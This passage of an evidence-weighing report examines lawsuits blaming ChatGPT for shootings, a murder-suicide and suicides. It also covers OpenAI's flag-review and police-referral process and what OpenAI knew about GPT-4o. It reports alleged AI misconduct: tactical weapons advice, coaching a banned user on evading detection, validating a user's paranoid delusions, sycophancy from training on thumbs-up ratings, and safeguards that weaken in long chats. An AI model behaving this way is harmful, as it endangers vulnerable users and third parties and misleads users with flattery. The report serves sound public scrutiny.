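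The two sides also disagree about updates that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025. The plaintiffs say the updates made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version after it gave her several cautious answers in a row, and said she would switch to another company's AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the motion. Her complaint is fairly persuasive evidence, because she wrote it at the time and had no lawsuit in mind. Still, she was using ChatGPT on the day of the attack, and a heavy user can cut back by 90% and still send many messages. The harm may also have come from a few answers. OpenAI's figures would be more useful if the company said whether ChatGPT gave the advice about weapons before or after the drop.

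According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch observed that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny what ChatGPT wrote. The same was true of OpenAI's answer in the Raine case.

### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. ChatGPT gave the man charged with the attack tactical advice just before the shooting, according to chat logs obtained for Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). The family of one of the people killed has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT enabled the attack, according to MLex's case-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

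ChatGPT's main alleged role here was to provide information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes what appears to be the same suit and says the plaintiff also accuses ChatGPT of encouraging the shooting. Encouragement is harder to argue from the exchange that *Mother Jones* describes, because a man who asks for tactical advice moments before an attack has probably already decided to carry it out. Earlier chats would be better evidence if they show him still undecided.

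OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. The timing also supports OpenAI's position on the warning, since no employee could have read a message, understood it and reached the police within a few minutes. It is a much weaker defense against the complaint that ChatGPT answered at all. ChatGPT can refuse automatically, as quickly as it can answer, so the family can argue that it should have refused even if a warning was impossible.

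### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. In Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, her estate's lawyers call their suit the first against OpenAI for causing a homicide. They allege that over months of conversation, ChatGPT "validated and amplified his paranoid delusions," including his belief that his mother was a threat to him.

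Soelberg's own estate has also sued, in federal court. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it largely repeated the mother's (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He ruled on whether two suits over the same deaths could proceed in two courts and did not assess the chats.

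Kang summarises the son's suit as claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him to murder his mother. The Answer San Diego describes a claim that the chats fed his delusions in the weeks before the killing. The first claim is much more serious and would need messages in which ChatGPT approved of violence. The second could be true even if ChatGPT never mentioned violence, because a man who is certain that his mother is trying to harm him may attack her without further prompting.

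His earlier mental instability, which Adams's estate acknowledges, is the obvious alternative explanation. People with paranoid delusions can find support for them in almost anything, including a television programme or a neighbour's parked car, but a chatbot can also respond to their theories in detail and repeatedly agree with them. The best evidence would come from comparing his beliefs about his mother before and after ChatGPT began discussing them. The estate's case would be far stronger if he first said she was dangerous after ChatGPT suggested it. If he already believed this, the chats may have only made him surer.

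### The North Carolina murder plot

James Gates, the plaintiff in what appears to be the North Carolina case, survived his wife's alleged plot to kill him. He can describe what happened at home, but the important messages were between his wife and ChatGPT.

The planning help he alleges is mainly information, which people normally seek after deciding to do harm. A spouse who had already decided to kill might have looked for the same information with a search engine. The suit would be stronger if the log showed that ChatGPT answered after she had made her purpose clear, or made suggestions she had not asked for. Either would be hard to explain as ordinary use of a reference tool.

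### Other explanations for the violence

In all the cases about information, OpenAI could argue that the attackers might have found the same facts elsewhere. This argument is somewhat persuasive for ChatGPT's last answer to Van Rootselaar, which consisted of generalities about school shootings that anyone who follows the news could have put together. The argument is weaker where ChatGPT allegedly helped her with a specific problem with her own equipment. A web page can't respond to one person's problem and suggest what to try next, although a knowledgeable friend could. The argument is barely relevant to the Soelberg case, because nobody says he lacked information.

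Van Rootselaar also had other influences. In *The ‘True Crime Community Stoplight Model’*, Herberhold (2026) concludes that Van Rootselaar was probably a member of the True Crime Community, an online fandom devoted to people who have committed mass attacks. Herberhold, a social worker who has researched the community undercover for more than three years, places her among the few members who feel both inspired by past attackers and able to copy them.

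Some of the warning signs Herberhold lists are years older than the chats in the lawsuits. Van Rootselaar's mother was promoting her child's YouTube channel about hunting and firearms in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Van Rootselaar had left school about four years before the attack. In October 2023 she wrote on Reddit that she had set fire to her house while on drugs and had recently left a psychiatric hospital. She also wrote there about loneliness and family trouble. Growing up around hunting helps explain how an isolated and unwell teenager was familiar with guns, though it is not by itself a sign of violence.

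This explanation also has weaknesses. Herberhold created the model herself and applied it to the case when she already knew what Van Rootselaar had done. She also stresses that membership of the fandom doesn't mean someone will become violent. Both the community and ChatGPT have a great many users, hardly any of whom kill, and nobody can say exactly what either contributed in this case.

After the attack, members of the fandom made admiring videos of Van Rootselaar and discussed her appearance, so ChatGPT's prediction that people would worship her was partly correct. If she belonged to the fandom, she had probably seen it treat earlier attackers the same way. ChatGPT may have strengthened a hope of fame she already had, but it is less likely to have created that hope.

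Another person may have known about the plan. US prosecutors have charged a Washington State woman with conspiracy in the attack, according to ABC News. They say she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the shooting and not to call the police. They allege that she kept to this agreement even after Van Rootselaar told the woman she had killed her own mother and half-brother. Neither the prosecutors nor the families have proved their allegations.

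If the charge is accurate, it weakens any suggestion that Van Rootselaar confided only in ChatGPT. A human accomplice could have given her the approval, practical help and promise of secrecy that the plaintiffs say she got from ChatGPT, though ChatGPT could also have contributed. If investigators put both sets of messages in date order, they might find that she asked ChatGPT about an idea she got from the woman, or that she took ChatGPT's answers to the woman.

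OpenAI says Van Rootselaar announced that she was moving to a competitor's model. If she did, that company's records might cover part of the last few months before the attack, when her use of ChatGPT was low.

### Evidence about people who never used ChatGPT

OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine was responsible for breaking its terms of use. It can't make that argument about the children in Tumbler Ridge or Suzanne Adams, because they took no part in the chats at issue. Their medical histories are also irrelevant to why they died, while Raine's is central to his parents' case.

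In other respects these plaintiffs have a harder task. They have to show that ChatGPT affected an attacker who then chose to hurt someone else, whereas families in the suicide cases have to show that it affected the person who died. The attacker's responsibility is hard to dispute, except perhaps where severe delusions were involved. The plaintiffs also know less about the user. Adam's parents could describe his sleep, schooling and moods, but a family whose child died at school may never have met Van Rootselaar.

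The violence cases also come to light differently, because reporters and police look for chats after an attack. They find attackers who used ChatGPT but not people it may have talked out of violence. Mother Jones lists a bombing in Las Vegas and a stabbing at a school in Finland among the other attacks since 2025 in which people allegedly used chatbots to prepare. Like the suicide cases, such a list can't show whether chatbots make violence more common. What the attackers typed and what the chatbots answered matter far more than the mere use of a chatbot.

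On the present evidence, the Florida State gunman intended to attack before he got the advice that *Mother Jones* describes, so it remains open whether the advice made the attack easier or deadlier. By contrast, the estate of Soelberg's mother says the chats contributed to his intention to kill her by strengthening the belief that gave him a reason to do it.

Van Rootselaar's case lies somewhere between the two. She brought up violence herself in the spring 2025 exchange and said she had never acted on her thoughts. Less than a year later, she killed eight people. Her intention may have grown because ChatGPT kept engaging with it, or she may have been moving towards violence anyway and told ChatGPT about it. The plaintiffs say the violent conversations began more than a year before the attack, so the complete logs should include messages older than the ones quoted here. Those messages could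 show whether she already wanted to kill people when she first brought up the subject.

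## How OpenAI reviewed flagged chats and decided whether to call the police

A teenager told ChatGPT that he wanted to shoot his classmates. OpenAI's software flagged the conversation, but nobody at the company read it until after the date he had planned for the attack. His case comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a reprint of an investigation *The Observer* published in November 2026.

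A former OpenAI employee told the story anonymously, and she found no sign that he had gone ahead. No known lawsuit concerns him. If he did nothing, there is no victim to sue, so his chat log is unlikely to come out in court the way Jesse Van Rootselaar's did. Outsiders have only the former employee's account. It is somewhat credible, because someone who only wanted to damage the company could have left out the harmless ending. But people tend to remember alarming cases from an old job better than routine ones, so his may not be typical.

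If she is right, the software did its part and the delay came afterwards, between the flag and the first human reader.

### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI described its procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which it posted on 28 April, the day before the first seven Tumbler Ridge suits. Combined with *The Observer*'s reporting on the backlog, the post gives this sequence:

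1. Automated systems scan users' messages and behaviour. They include classifiers, blocklists, language models that reason about what a message means, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful ones.
2. A flagged chat or account waits in a queue for human review.
3. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for a closer look.
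4. If the user broke a serious enough rule, OpenAI bans the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. A limited number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria.
6. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

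Most bans for violence stop at the fourth step. OpenAI tells the user that they broke its rules and does not notify anyone else.

The post is OpenAI's own account of how its system is meant to work, and it gives no timing for any step. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access "immediately" once it has determined that someone deserves a ban. That aim only covers what happens after a person makes the decision, so a flagged chat could go unread for a week without OpenAI falling short of it. The teenager's chats had apparently been flagged but were still awaiting a decision.

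The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with millions of messages. Reports put its size at between 12 and 60 people, and it was not staffed around the clock. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so even a team of 60 would have more than 15 million users per reviewer.

The reviewers' workload depends more on the number of flags than on the number of users, but OpenAI did not give the number of flags in its April post. If, for illustration, the software flagged one user in 10,000 each week, a team of 60 would have 90,000 accounts to read, or 1,500 each. At five minutes per account, every reviewer would need 125 hours a week. Five minutes is also very little time to read messages in context, as OpenAI describes. Adam Raine's account alone contained 377 messages flagged for self-harm, according to his parents' lawyers.

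The lack of night cover matters most for the threats that OpenAI says it reports. If a user types a threat late in the evening, to be carried out the next morning, no one reviews it until staff start work, and by then it may be too late to act.

OpenAI could shorten the queue by making its classifiers less sensitive, but they would then miss more dangerous people. It could also hire more reviewers, which would mean more strangers reading private conversations. The *Observer* article opens with a woman who felt that she read people's diaries for a living, and many of those people presumably would never hurt anyone. OpenAI says it limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality. Privacy is a good reason to restrict which chats people read, but it doesn't justify leaving chats in a queue once software has flagged them for review.

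Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has defended the people who do this work. In a statement that OPB published in September 2026, he said the staff "care so deeply about keeping people safe." He was responding to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, two months before the *Observer* investigation, and did not address whether there were enough staff.

### The Tumbler Ridge decision of June 2025

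OpenAI staff read Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025, eight months before she attacked the school, so slow review was not to blame for what happened.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning," according to one of the April lawsuits. The software sent the account to human reviewers. The plaintiffs say the case reached the Intelligence and Investigations team, which specializes in threat assessment and counterterrorism, and that the team urged OpenAI to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. OpenAI closed the account but did not alert the RCMP, and Van Rootselaar opened another account.

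Both sides agree that the chats were flagged, that people reviewed them, and that OpenAI banned the user but did not refer the case to the police. They disagree about what the reviewers concluded, who decided against a referral and why.

Evidence from outside the lawsuits includes a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI staff had debated whether to warn the police. The newspaper's later analysis of the chats, *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026), found dozens in which Van Rootselaar planned violence or role-played or imagined mass shootings. The plaintiffs' latest account is in an amended complaint by Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant killed at the school. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) summarises that complaint, OpenAI's letter to Canadian officials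 of 26 February 2026, and the company's motion to dismiss.

| Version | What happened in June 2025 | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | Staff debated whether to warn the police | Reporting on the company, and later an analysis of the chats |
| The plaintiffs | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral; the company rejected it twice, and its global affairs team overruled the safety staff | Complaints, partly based on belief and not first-hand knowledge |
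| OpenAI | Reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning"; neither the head of global affairs nor Sam Altman was involved | A letter to Canadian officials, a statement by Kwon and a court motion |

The reported debate suggests that at least some employees took the case seriously enough to consider calling the police, which makes it hard to dismiss the plaintiffs' story as an invention. The reporting doesn't establish who settled the debate or why. The newspaper's headline also goes too far if it refers to June 2025, because OpenAI noticed the warning signs, had people review them and banned the user. OpenAI's critics have a better case that this was not enough.

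Some of the worst exchanges, including one of those about fame and the one on the day of the attack, took place on the second account, so the staff who made the decision in June 2025 could not have known about them. A fair judgement of their decision has to use only the chats from before the ban, which are harder to pick out now that the outcome is known.

### Who overruled whom

The claim about the global affairs team comes from the 30 suits that survivors filed in September 2026. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations and public policy. One complaint, by seventh-grade teacher Deidre Rushlow, alleges that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command," and that Altman ratified it. Lehane is not a defendant.

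Rushlow's lawyers make this claim "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet support with direct knowledge. The claim covers Lehane and everyone who works under him, which suggests that the lawyers did not know who had made the decision.

Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. OpenAI also says in its motion that Altman was not involved.

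On this point, OpenAI's version is more persuasive. Kwon's denial is specific, and internal emails could quickly disprove it if it were untrue. But he is not a neutral witness. If the investigators and the lawyers both answer to him, he is defending a decision that was probably made in his own part of the company. In his statement to NPR, as OPB quotes it, he also doesn't deny that investigators recommended a referral. Even if the families are wrong about Lehane, they could still be right that someone senior rejected the advice of the company's own specialists.

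The claim that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice is more precise and may come from company records. If it does, it is much stronger evidence than the claim about Lehane. But a complaint doesn't have to reveal its sources, and lawyers can misread a record. For example, an employee who writes "should we refer this?" may be recommending a referral or only asking about one. The original messages and any written assessment of the account would settle this.

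### Credible but not imminent

The plaintiffs say the investigators determined that Van Rootselaar's chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people." OpenAI says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning." Both statements can be true, because a threat can be credible without being imminent, and Van Rootselaar did not attack anyone for another eight months.

In that case, the main fault was in the rule. Requiring a threat to be imminent makes more sense for police officers deciding whether to break down a door than for a company deciding whether to pass on information, because a warning is most useful when there is still time to look into it. The teenager's case in the *Observer* investigation shows the opposite problem. His threat had a date, so it would have been imminent at some point, but nobody read it in time. A strict imminence test works only if a reviewer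 reads the chat when the danger is close but the police still have time to prevent it.

A strict test is defensible because many people write violent things that they will never do, and a referral can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a story or having a bad night. Kwon said his teams try to identify warning signs while protecting users' privacy. The number of harmless people a looser rule would send to the police depends on how common violent messages are.

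OpenAI also points out that more than 10,000 messages did not mention Tumbler Ridge Secondary School or any plaintiff. This supports its claim that staff could not have identified a target. But ABC News reported that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. If she did so before June 2025, the police would have had a small town to search and probably only one secondary school to consider.

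### The alleged motive

The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders "were simply unwilling to call the police on their own product." It argues that reporting to the RCMP would have meant handing over logs that showed ChatGPT "actively coaching a teenager through mass murder," which would have exposed the company to lawsuits and hurt its valuation. In its motion, OpenAI denies that it was protecting its valuation, its public image or a future stock market listing.

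Like any company, OpenAI had an interest in avoiding bad publicity, but that is not evidence that anyone acted on it. The complaint's argument also relies partly on hindsight. In June 2025 there had been no massacre to be liable for, and several of the most damaging exchanges had not happened yet, including the one in which ChatGPT allegedly coached her on avoiding detection after the ban. Executives who wanted to limit the company's liability might also have decided that reporting her was safer, since keeping quiet about a future killer was an obvious risk.

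Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that nobody examines these safety systems except the companies that profit from them. This broader criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motive in this case. Marple uses his own name, which makes him easier to hold to account than an anonymous source, but he also has an interest in the subject because he now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that works to identify AI risks. He was on the team the year before the June 2025 decision about Van Rootselaar, so he can give a first-hand account of how the company was organised, but not of that decision.

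### The ban and the second account

After OpenAI decided not to call the police, its only protection against Van Rootselaar was the ban, which failed. OpenAI says it found information tied to her second account only after the shooting, once her identity became public, and then gave it to the police.

This sequence could mean that OpenAI had enough information to connect the accounts but never looked, or that it did not know who she was until her name appeared in the news. The first would be a worse failure. OpenAI could clear this up by saying which details the two accounts had in common, such as a phone number, a device or a payment card.

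According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar also used her second account to tell ChatGPT that OpenAI had deactivated her previous one for violent content. Harmless users are probably much less likely to say this and then go on discussing mass murder for months than to complain about losing an account. If the complaint is accurate, a classifier that looked for this combination would have had a good chance of finding her.

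A ban also has a drawback that a referral does not, because it alerts the user that someone has noticed without bringing in anyone who could help or intervene. A referral would have given the information to police, who could have visited the house and might have spoken to Van Rootselaar or her mother in the summer of 2025 and asked about the guns. Nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack.

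Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police when the company first flagged the account. Kwon later said that he thought about the victims every day. The apology does not settle whether staff broke OpenAI's rules at the time or followed rules that were inadequate. The changes OpenAI made to its criteria for alerting the police suggest that it came to see the old criteria as part of the problem.

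### How the threshold changed

OpenAI had told the public about police referrals before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* covers a post that OpenAI published amid reporting on a murder-suicide in Connecticut, apparently the Soelberg case. The policy in that post allowed reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others.

Three changes at OpenAI respond to failures in the Tumbler Ridge case. Sixteen days after the attack, the company wrote to Canadian officials that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. It also planned direct contact with the Canadian authorities and was improving its detection of people who return after a ban.

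The April post explains that "flexible" means OpenAI's staff can now find an imminent and credible risk even if a user doesn't spell out "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. This is a real change on paper. According to the letter to Canada, the old test was credible and imminent "planning," whereas the new one is "risk," and someone can be a risk without having described a plan. By June 2025 Van Rootselaar had apparently named no school and no date, so hers looks like the kind of case OpenAI had in mind. The company's point about the 10,000 messages would be a much weaker reason not to report her under the new criteria than under the old ones.

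The word "imminent" is still there, so how much has changed in practice depends on how reviewers interpret it and on their structured criteria, which the post does not include. A reviewer who takes "imminent" to mean the next few days could still decide against reporting someone whose attack is eight months away.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager, so such an alert might have reached her mother if OpenAI had offered it in 2025. But the two would have needed linked accounts, and a teenager who is hiding something has good reason not to link them. A parent can also be in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

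OpenAI announced its latest changes on 30 October 2026 in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The company described new limits on what ChatGPT will say about weapons and past attacks. It also said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. It is also working on alerts to parents about such pauses.

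Ending chats automatically could reduce the delay that the *Observer* investigation describes, because software can stop a conversation without waiting for a reviewer. It would not warn the classmates. As with a ban, users may also get around it by opening another chat or moving to a different company's chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI said the rollout would begin within weeks but gave no start date for any single measure, and that its post does not define the warning signs ChatGPT will look for.

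### More than 200 referrals in three months

In the same post, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about two a day, or one for every 4.5 million weekly ChatGPT users over the three months.

The number shows that OpenAI now reports users regularly, but it is little evidence of how well the company chooses them. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the post omits which countries or agencies received the reports, how many reports involved a threat to a particular person, and how many led to an arrest or a charge. The post also gives no figure for an earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether the more flexible criteria led to more referrals.

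Two other missing numbers would be even more useful: how many flagged users the staff considered reporting but decided not to, a group that included Van Rootselaar, and how many of the 200 turned out to be harmless. Without them, readers can't tell from the figure of 200 whether the system is careful, misses most of the danger, or sends the police to the wrong homes.

OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from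 his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

If the accusation is true, this referral may have saved a child's life, and it shows that a warning from OpenAI can reach police in another country. But it can't be one of the 200. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around 20 June, and OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. The second story, from a Florida television station, is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, which isn't obviously a violent plot. OpenAI presumably chose its best public examples, and neither clearly supports its claim about the third quarter.

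The farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a lot to his client's defence, for instance if ChatGPT treated the conversation as fiction or introduced the violent ideas itself. If the lawyer is right, OpenAI can report a user without handing over ChatGPT's replies, so a call to the RCMP would not necessarily have exposed them, contrary to what the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits claim. However, the police could have asked for the replies later, and a company that withholds its product's replies may well be worried about what they would reveal.

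OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the number of requests that governments sent to the company in the first half of 2026. There were 146 for the content of users' chats or files, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. These requests are different from referrals, in which OpenAI approaches the authorities.

According to the same page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, over the same six months. That is about 700 a day, compared with two a day for violence. The gap does not prove that OpenAI neglects threats of violence, because US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. No such fingerprint can show whether a teenager's threat against his classmates is serious. Still, OpenAI can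 evidently count its reports to the authorities exactly and publish the result, so it could have given a more precise figure than "over 200".

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, which may give more detail. The first edition, due in early 2027, is supposed to explain how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data." OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular statistic. The most valuable one would be the time between a chat being flagged and a person first reading it, because readers could check the former employee's account directly against it.

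The first edition will cover July to December 2026, starting more than a year after the decision about Van Rootselaar and several months after OpenAI loosened its criteria. Unless the company adds older figures, readers won't be able to compare the new system with the old one.

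## What OpenAI knew about GPT-4o and what it told the public

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google announced new models. The plaintiffs say the company rushed the launch, learned over the next year that the model could harm people, and kept telling the public it was safe. These claims concern a model that hundreds of millions of people used, unlike the dispute over what some employees knew about Jesse Van Rootselaar's account.

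Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a complaint on 1 June 2026 that collects much of the evidence. It is 83 pages long, and most of its 128 footnotes cite news articles, academic studies and OpenAI's own posts. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief," as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs did with their claim about Chris Lehane. The complaint is therefore fairly good evidence of what OpenAI told the public but much weaker evidence of what happened inside the company.

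### The testing before the release

Florida alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 of Google's plans, moved up its own launch, and did one week of safety testing when months were needed. It also alleges that safety staff asked for more time and that Sam Altman personally overruled them.

*The Washington Post* reported the one-week figure in July 2024, citing a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests new models for catastrophic risks. That person called the schedule "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it." Another employee said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Florida quotes all of this but leaves out the team member's view that a week had been enough to complete the tests. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for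 staff. Florida gives no source for its claim that Altman overruled anyone.

The preparedness tests also had little to do with the harms alleged in these lawsuits. They covered cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. Several more months of these tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager over thousands of messages. A better argument for the plaintiffs is that OpenAI should have used the extra time to test for that.

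OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's risks and the tests for them, in August 2024, almost three months after the launch. According to the card, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model between March and late June. Testing as a whole therefore took much longer than a week, although some of it happened after the public launch.

The card also contains a passage that helps the plaintiffs. OpenAI wrote that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, and warned that people might come to rely on it emotionally. It described the cases it had seen as apparently harmless and said the subject needed more study. The card shows that OpenAI had identified emotional dependence as a risk by August 2024, a month before Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly, though it does not show that the company expected anyone to die.

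Florida emphasises what former employees have said. It claims that the rushed review led two senior scientists, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to leave OpenAI. They left in the week of the launch, but the state cites no evidence that the review was the reason. Leike wrote publicly on 17 May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He was describing the previous few years, and his team worked on controlling future AI systems far more powerful than GPT-4o. Florida says OpenAI promised that team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1% or 2%. If so, the company broke a promise about safety, but the promise concerned the dangers of those future systems, not GPT-4o. William Saunders, another member of the team who criticised the company's priorities, had left in February 2024 and could not have seen the final tests.

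The complaint's most direct internal evidence is a message about an earlier model. According to *The New Yorker*, whose reporting Florida relies on heavily, Altman told OpenAI's president in 2023 that the company's lawyers had said a coming model did not need a safety review. When someone asked the general counsel about this, he replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." He wrote this at the time, with no lawsuit at stake, so it is more persuasive than a later recollection. The message suggests that Altman was willing to skip a review in 2023, but it cannot show that he did so in 2024, and courts often limit the use of past conduct to prove that someone behaved the same way again.

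### The rules on self-harm conversations

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and uses them in training. In their amended complaint, the Raines compare three versions of the rules on self-harm.

Lawyers for Adam's family say OpenAI's guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. Under the new rule, the model "should not change or quit the conversation" when users expressed suicidal thoughts. The lawyers say that on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section about taking care in risky situations.

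The Raines base their charge of intentional misconduct on their inference that OpenAI knowingly removed a protection to keep people talking. The rules only partly support that charge. In the same passages, OpenAI told the model to encourage users to seek help, and the February version still prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the Raines' quotations are fair, ChatGPT's worst answers to Adam broke OpenAI's rules. Those answers could still reflect a serious defect, but it is hard to say the company intended them.

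A rule against ending the conversation carries a risk because the model has to respond well every time. If, hypothetically, 1% of its replies to a suicidal user were harmful and each reply was independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 300 would be about 95%. A refusal is much cruder, but it avoids this problem.

A member of OpenAI's safety team has said that outside experts favoured continued dialogue. The company may have followed that advice and also liked its effect on usage. The published rules show only what changed and when, so finding out which reason the writers discussed would require their drafts and emails.

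### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, and for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This rewarded praise, because someone who shares a business plan is more likely to click thumbs-up if ChatGPT calls it brilliant than if it points out that the plan will lose money.

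OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. It said the new signal had weakened another that had kept sycophancy in check, and that ChatGPT's memory could make the problem worse. Before the release, the company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it sided with the trial users over the testers.

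OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Users complained about the flattery almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first post, on 29 April, it admitted that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous," a line that Florida quotes. In its second post, on 2 May, it wrote that this kind of behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

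For suits over later events, the second post is some of the best evidence of what OpenAI knew. The company wrote it about its own product more than two months before Zane Shamblin died.

OpenAI's admission helps the Raines' case much less, because Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the company released the update. Florida names him first in a list of five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect," and then quotes the admission as if it described the model all five had used. OpenAI was describing a version that was available for only a few days. GPT-4o may well have been too agreeable before and after that, but the post does not establish it.

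Florida also calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into deeper conversations. OpenAI's posts describe a mistake, and a company that wanted this result would have had little reason to withdraw it so quickly. Still, OpenAI chose to train its model on what users liked, and the harm from that choice was foreseeable. The state could make this more modest argument without proving that anyone wanted to manipulate people.

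Florida's evidence of sycophancy includes a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is poor evidence because most people ask for harmless things, such as a shorter version of an email, and a helpful program should say yes far more often than no. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied Allan Brooks's chat log and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is better evidence, because Brooks's mathematical discovery was imaginary and ChatGPT should not have agreed with him. But it is only one log, and Adler examined it because the conversation had gone badly.

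### The admission about long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training could degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that went against its safeguards. This closely resembles what the Raines say happened to their son.

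OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time," without saying when. If its staff knew before April 2025, the company had kept quiet about a weakness that most affected its heaviest users, some of whom were its most vulnerable. If they learned it from reviewing Adam's chats, they could not have warned his parents. The plaintiffs infer that OpenAI knew earlier. The phrase "over time" slightly supports that inference because it suggests more than one incident, but dated test results or incident reports would be much better evidence.

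Because of the post, OpenAI can no longer say it was unaware of the problem after 26 August 2025, which makes the post useful to any state suing over later advertising. Florida doesn't cite it, although it would be stronger evidence than much of what the state does cite.

### The state lawsuits

Texas and California have joined the nine states that had sued by mid-October, bringing the total to at least 11. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. By 17 November California had also sued, accusing the company of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

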